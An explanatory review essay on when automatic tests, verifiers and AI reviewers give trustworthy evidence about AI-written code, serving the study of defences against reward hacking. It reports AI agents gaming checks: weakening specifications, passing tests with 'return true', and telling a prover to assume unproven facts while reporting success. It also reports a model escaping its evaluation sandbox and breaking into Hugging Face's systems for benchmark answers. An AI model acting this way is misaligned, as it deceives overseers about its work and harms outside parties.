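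Thin test suites have not always done this kind of damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks. Rewards for one copy were based on the original tests, about three per task, and rewards for the other on about a hundred newer tests per task. Zhang fixed the main predictions and methods before collecting the data. The original tests inflated the rewards by 8.37 points, and about half of the falsely accepted programs had real bugs. But after 400 training steps, the two copies differed by 0.2 points on new tasks.

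The false acceptances did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that the tests were probably rewarding existing mistakes rather than teaching the model new exploits. The result probably differs from that of Egashira and colleagues because their error applied more widely. Starting with "Certainly" was rewarded on every sum, whereas a weak MBPP test accepts particular wrong programs for one task, so no single habit is rewarded on all the tasks. Zhang's models were small and the tasks short, and a larger model trained for longer might find such a habit.

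False rejections can also do harm. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematical answers were correct, often because the checker could not handle their format or notation. Correcting such rejections raised a trained model's final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. The survey finds that whether a model can find and repeat a checker's error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. The evidence comes from a narrow range of systems, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

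### Proofs as rewards

A program verifier won't accept a program that violates its specification, but using one in training creates two other problems. Early in training, nearly every attempt at a full proof fails, so all the attempts in a group receive the same reward and the model learns nothing. A model that can edit the specification can also make the proof easy, for example by weakening the specification for a sorting function until it allows one that always returns an empty list.

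*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem with partial credit. A verifier splits a proof into obligations, for example that the output is in order, that the loop ends, and that the program never reads beyond the end of a list. The reward depends on the weighted share of these that the model proves. Ma and colleagues fix the set of obligations before the model starts, so it cannot raise its score by adding trivial ones.

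To deal with the second problem, a separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for commands that tell the verifier to assume something without proof. The audit overrides the verifier, which produces this order of scores:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
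| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

Submitting nothing scores lower than an honest attempt that fails, so the scoring encourages the model to try. A wrong program can still receive partial credit. For example, a function that always returns an empty list meets several of the proof obligations for sorting, but it scores at most 1, while a complete proof scores at least 2.

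On tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the language Dafny, this training raised the share of verified solutions from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%. Both figures come from programs the researchers had kept out of training. On tasks from *SWE-Proof*, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%.

Those *SWE-Proof* proofs concern simplified versions of the projects' code, written for the verifier. When the agent also had to patch the real project, the share of patches that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. This improvement is the better evidence that the training helped with practical work, because the tests were not part of the proof. More than a quarter of the patches still failed, although the tests may have wrongly rejected some of them.

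The audit protects a specification even if it is faulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a review of five benchmarks for formal proofs that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them confirmed by machine. The problems included statements with no real content and others that nobody could prove. A model trained on a statement with no content can earn the full reward for a valid proof of it, and neither the verifier nor the audit will find anything wrong.

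## When can a loop of automatic checks be relied on?

In a fully closed loop, AI systems write the specification, the code, the tests and any proof, and review one another's work until every check passes. The checks reveal inconsistencies between these parts, but not a misreading of the request that affects all of them. The strength of a pass as evidence that the work meets the original request therefore depends on what enters the loop from outside.

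### What enters from outside

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to company systems, has come close to a closed loop. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team with two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. Its technology chief describes the rules in a manifesto, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (Justin McCarthy, 2026).

The agents soon found that a function that only contains `return true` passes many narrow tests. The team therefore moved to "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often stores them separately from the code. A language model judges the runs, and the team tracks the share that would probably satisfy the user.

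StrongDM's software has to work with services such as Slack and Okta, so agents also built imitations of these services and can run thousands of scenarios an hour on them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, reports that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The team also required the imitations to work with popular client libraries, the ready-made code for connecting to the real services. Most of these libraries and documents come from outside StrongDM, so relying on them can reveal a misreading that its agents share. People on the team supply specifications and choose scenarios.

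Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the AI that judges the software may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it. It adds that no industry standard sets a minimum satisfaction score, and that nobody who has read the code will be available to explain a failure. Justin McCarthy's account gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works.

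Other developers rely on a detailed specification. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a loop in which the same specification guides the code and determines the expected test results. It calls this loop "self-correcting by design", which is reasonable for coding errors. But if the specification sends refunds to a customer's newest card when the company wants them to go to the card used for the purchase, the code and the tests will both follow the specification, and the loop won't detect the mistake.

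### More reviewers, same premises

Adding AI reviewers might not expose the refund mistake. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who work from the same requirements, environment model and tests may examine the program more thoroughly, but they gain no new evidence that these are right. Ten reviewers could all correctly confirm that the program sends refunds to the newest card and still not discover that it shouldn't.

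Reviewers can still notice that a document is unclear. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had AI models write tests from the specifications of three small services before seeing any code. The models raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. Claude usually noticed two of the five points that the researchers had deliberately left open in one specification, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. No model asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which the researchers also considered open.

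A team can measure whether a reviewer shares the builder's blind spots. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. If a reviewer misses 30% of the builder's flaws but 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. It would be about 1 if the reviewer and builder failed independently. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of flaws are about equally hard to find. Ghanem also stresses that no automatic check can decide what the specification should require.

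Krentsel and colleagues therefore add an outer loop, which uses evidence from outside the checks. Suppose a customer complains that a refund went to the wrong card. The team then takes five steps:

1. It saves the evidence needed to reproduce the problem.
2. It works out whether the program, the requirements, the environment model, the evaluator or an operational safeguard has to change.
3. It makes that change.
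4. It runs the inner loop again.
5. It releases the new version gradually, with conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover.

If the team only patches the program, the faulty requirement stays in place, and the next agent that rewrites the code may bring the error back.

The outer loop also tests assumptions about the environment. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in its sandbox and reached the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's answers. The evaluators had assumed the sandbox was isolated. Krentsel and colleagues recommend recording isolation as an assumption and verifying it before each evaluation.

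Learning from failures is acceptable only if the failures are survivable and somebody notices them. Krentsel and colleagues would therefore treat agent-written code as possibly compromised, give it few permissions, and have programs monitor important assumptions while the code runs. If nobody is available to settle an open question, they would limit the agent to actions that people can reverse.

### Four recommendations

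*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmark designers require machine-checked proofs. The researchers gave 189 small programming tasks in Lean to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. In 60% of the tasks for Claude and 53% for GPT-5.1, the model's program passed its tests, but the model could not prove it right or wrong in up to 50 attempts each way. The researchers accept that most of these programs were probably correct, but object that users had no verified reason to believe so. These figures reflect how well the models wrote proofs at the time, and Claude's later proofs about 123 libraries show how quickly that has improved.

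Amrollahi and colleagues do not claim that all software tasks can be fully verified, or that proofs remove mistakes in specifications. They would keep tests, and they want experts to review each benchmark specification once, after which researchers can reuse it for every model they evaluate.

When a company is deciding whether to release AI-written software, Sion and April would not accept tests written by the AI that built it as sufficient evidence. A separate AI verifier would write tests from the specification before seeing the code, and the builder would receive failing examples but never the tests themselves. People would approve a "Verification Contract" in advance, listing what the verifier has to demonstrate, for example that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. The final report would also list what nobody had verified, such as simultaneous retries on several servers.

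Their experiment tested only part of this proposal. The researchers planted 46 faults, each in a correct version of one of the three services, and compared which tests caught them. Tests written by the builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 85% on average, while tests written by the same model in a fresh context caught 95%. The builder had usually programmed the relevant behaviour correctly but not tested it. Tests by a verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, also caught 85%. The fresh Claude verifier used about 126,000 extra tokens (units of text) per run and received feedback on mutants (deliberately altered versions of the code) that its tests had missed, which may explain some of its advantage.

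The experiment could not show whether independent verification stops bad releases, because every program the builder finished was correct. However, the fresh Claude verifier's tests blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs, mainly because the researchers' software ran some tests incorrectly. After they fixed this, the tests still blocked eight. The study did not try contracts or human approval.

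Some practitioners think good tests can replace reading the code. In a March 2026 blog post, Doug Turnbull, who teaches courses on search software, compares tests to source code that an AI "compiles" into a program. In his view, if the program fails, the developers left out a test. This approach suits a new web application, where the AI's default login screen is probably good enough and developers can add tests for the details they care about. But the AI has to guess whatever the tests leave open, whereas an ordinary compiler starts from a complete program. Blaming a failure on a missing test also doesn't help developers find that test before the program fails.

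In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) asked why unproved software worked so well. By one analysis, software errors explained only about ten of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers. Hoare credited careful management, severe testing, correcting the errors users encountered, and over-engineering. Telephone exchanges, for example, ran programs that checked their data tables and reset suspicious entries to safe values.

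Hoare thought the main value of tests was to reveal faults in the programmers' methods. When a product fails a test in a factory, engineers examine the production line as well as the product. Passing severe tests at the first attempt is therefore good evidence that a program's makers use sound methods. When an AI agent revises its code until the tests pass, the final pass provides no such evidence. A company could recover some of this evidence by recording how often the agent's first attempts pass tests it has never seen.

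Hoare distinguished bugs that cause failures immediately from bugs that hardly ever do. If users report a hundred rare errors a year, and each would recur only once in 5,000 years, the program contains about 500,000 such errors. Hoare explained that users can live with them because they use programs in highly repetitive ways. This is less reassuring for software exposed to attackers, who deliberately look for unusual inputs.

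These recommendations suit different programs, so they conflict less than they seem to. A benchmark task has a fixed specification that many people reuse, whereas a small web application may change every week. Hoare's examples had been in use for years, and he still recommended proof for the most critical parts of large systems, where timing errors can stay hidden for years.

Some disagreements are about facts. Stanford Law School expects little from an AI judge that resembles the builder, but in Sion and April's experiment a fresh copy of the same model did better than a competitor's model. That experiment covered only one pair of models and three small services, so it can't settle the question. Amrollahi and colleagues think specifications are easier to review than test suites, although experts have missed many faults in AI-written specifications.

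### An assurance case for a restaurant's card payments

An assurance case sets out the reasons for relying on a particular system. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, describe it as a structured way to show that a system meets its safety requirements. The case states a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect them. It should also list *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the argument, such as missing evidence.

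Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers must refute each defeater, reduce the problem, or record it as a remaining doubt. If a significant doubt remains, the main claim fails. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why engineers dismissed a defeater and what they assumed, so reviewers can reopen the question if circumstances change.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) provides material for such a case. It examines payment software that Claude models wrote for a Thai restaurant Dubray owns in Kirkland, Washington. The restaurant's register has to agree with the card terminal and with Finix, the payment processor. The register has no direct connection to the terminal, so it checks Finix for updates every two seconds.

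Dubray also used Claude models to audit the code. They ran the unmodified program with an emulator that imitates Finix and recorded 101 steps, each with the state before an action, the action and the resulting state. A handwritten specification reproduced the resulting state exactly for all 101 steps. As a control, removing either of two subtle rules from the specification made exactly three steps fail.

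A model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, then looked for sequences that broke the requirements. The normal payment paths were correct, but the audit found seven gaps in how the program handled failures. In the most serious one, staff press "cancel" while a payment request is still on its way to Finix, so Finix has nothing to cancel yet. The request then arrives, the customer taps a card, and Finix charges it. The register shows the payment as cancelled and keeps no record that would help recover the charge. Another gap let the register mark a $21.80 order as paid after a charge of only $16.80.

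One request to Finix's own test service exposed an error in the program. When a register repeats a payment request, Finix returns the existing payment's identifier inside a link. The program and the emulator both expected it in a different field, so the program's procedure for recovering duplicate payments could never run with the real service. The 101 matches could not have revealed this because the emulator contained the same error.

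An early repair automatically refunded partial payments. Dubray rejected it because the register has no separate refund permissions, so the repair would have let every employee issue refunds. The rule against this was not in the code or the recorded steps, and the audit could not have found it without the owner.

An assurance case for the repaired program might look like this:

| Part | Content |
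|---|---|
| Claim | Every successful charge is recorded against its order, or leaves a record that staff or software can use to recover it. |
| Evidence from the model | A search of all 376 reachable states found no violation under the assumptions below, even with several kinds of failure allowed at once. |
| Evidence from running code | All 23 test scenarios ended correctly with the emulator. |
| Evidence from outside | Finix's test service showed the real format of its reply to a duplicate request, and the repaired program accepts it. |
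| Assumptions | There is one terminal and one order. The register doesn't crash during a payment, its database works, and Finix keeps the same interface. |

The defeaters matter as much as the evidence:

| Possible defeater | Response |
|---|---|
| The emulator is wrong about Finix in other ways. | This doubt remains. The outside test covered one kind of reply and did not use a card terminal. |
| The register crashes or its database fails. | Dubray accepts the risk, because staff are present, bills are small, customers can pay cash, and logs help staff trace charges. |
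| The recovery procedure never runs. | This doubt remains. The search showed that recovery stays possible, not that it happens. An alert for old unresolved charges would help. |
| The restaurant uses a different version. | Dubray deliberately left the production code unchanged in the study, so the claim covers the restaurant only after someone installs the repairs. |

*Loop Engineering* (2026) addresses version errors by attaching every piece of evidence to a particular claim and version of the software. A test of the repaired copy then can't count as evidence about the old program. The paper also separates evidence for different claims, such as a local test and a check that the live service is working.

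This case reasonably supports using the repaired program in a small restaurant, where a mistake usually costs the price of a meal. It would not be enough for a bank or a restaurant with several terminals. *HoldSpec* (2026), a study of temporary holds on card payments, addresses doubts about an emulator more directly by testing its model against a payment provider's own interface.

### When a pass is strong evidence

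The verdict of automatic checks is stronger when the task is bounded, as it is for sorting numbers and sometimes for speeding up an existing program. Krentsel and colleagues note that the old program shows what the new one should do, so an agent doesn't have to infer every detail from a written description. But the old program may contain errors.

A check from an independent source can catch mistakes that the builder's own checks repeat. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software for which AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. The prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it was given. One component used SSH, a standard for secure remote connections, in which both computers calculate encryption keys from the same values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of those values. The opening exchange still appeared to work, and the component's proofs passed because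 they covered only errors such as overflow.

The first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the component against OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people. If the agent had written both ends of the connection with the same swap, both ends would have calculated matching keys and the test would have passed.

People can correct a misreading only if they notice it, and they notice it more easily in a short specification. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) reports an online-banking case study whose author reviewed the specification and never read the code line by line. One rule and its proof still applied unchanged after the program had grown substantially. But when specifications were longer than a few pages, the AI sometimes silently left out tasks or whole sections.

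The agent should not be able to fit its work to the final check. Hoare suggested preparing more tests than anyone would have time to run and choosing among them at random at the last minute. Withheld tests also help with AI agents, as long as the agent doesn't keep revising its work in response to the results. The agent also must not be able to weaken the check. In Philipp's project, one agent told the prover to assume facts that it had failed to prove, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, an agent instead excluded code from the proof in many places.

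Weaker checks can be enough when ordinary use reveals errors quickly and people can easily repair the damage. A customer list in the wrong order is easy to notice and fix. But encryption software may leak a secret through tiny differences in how long it runs, even while every message arrives correctly. Users would probably never notice the leak, so Philipp added timing tests to the loop before release.
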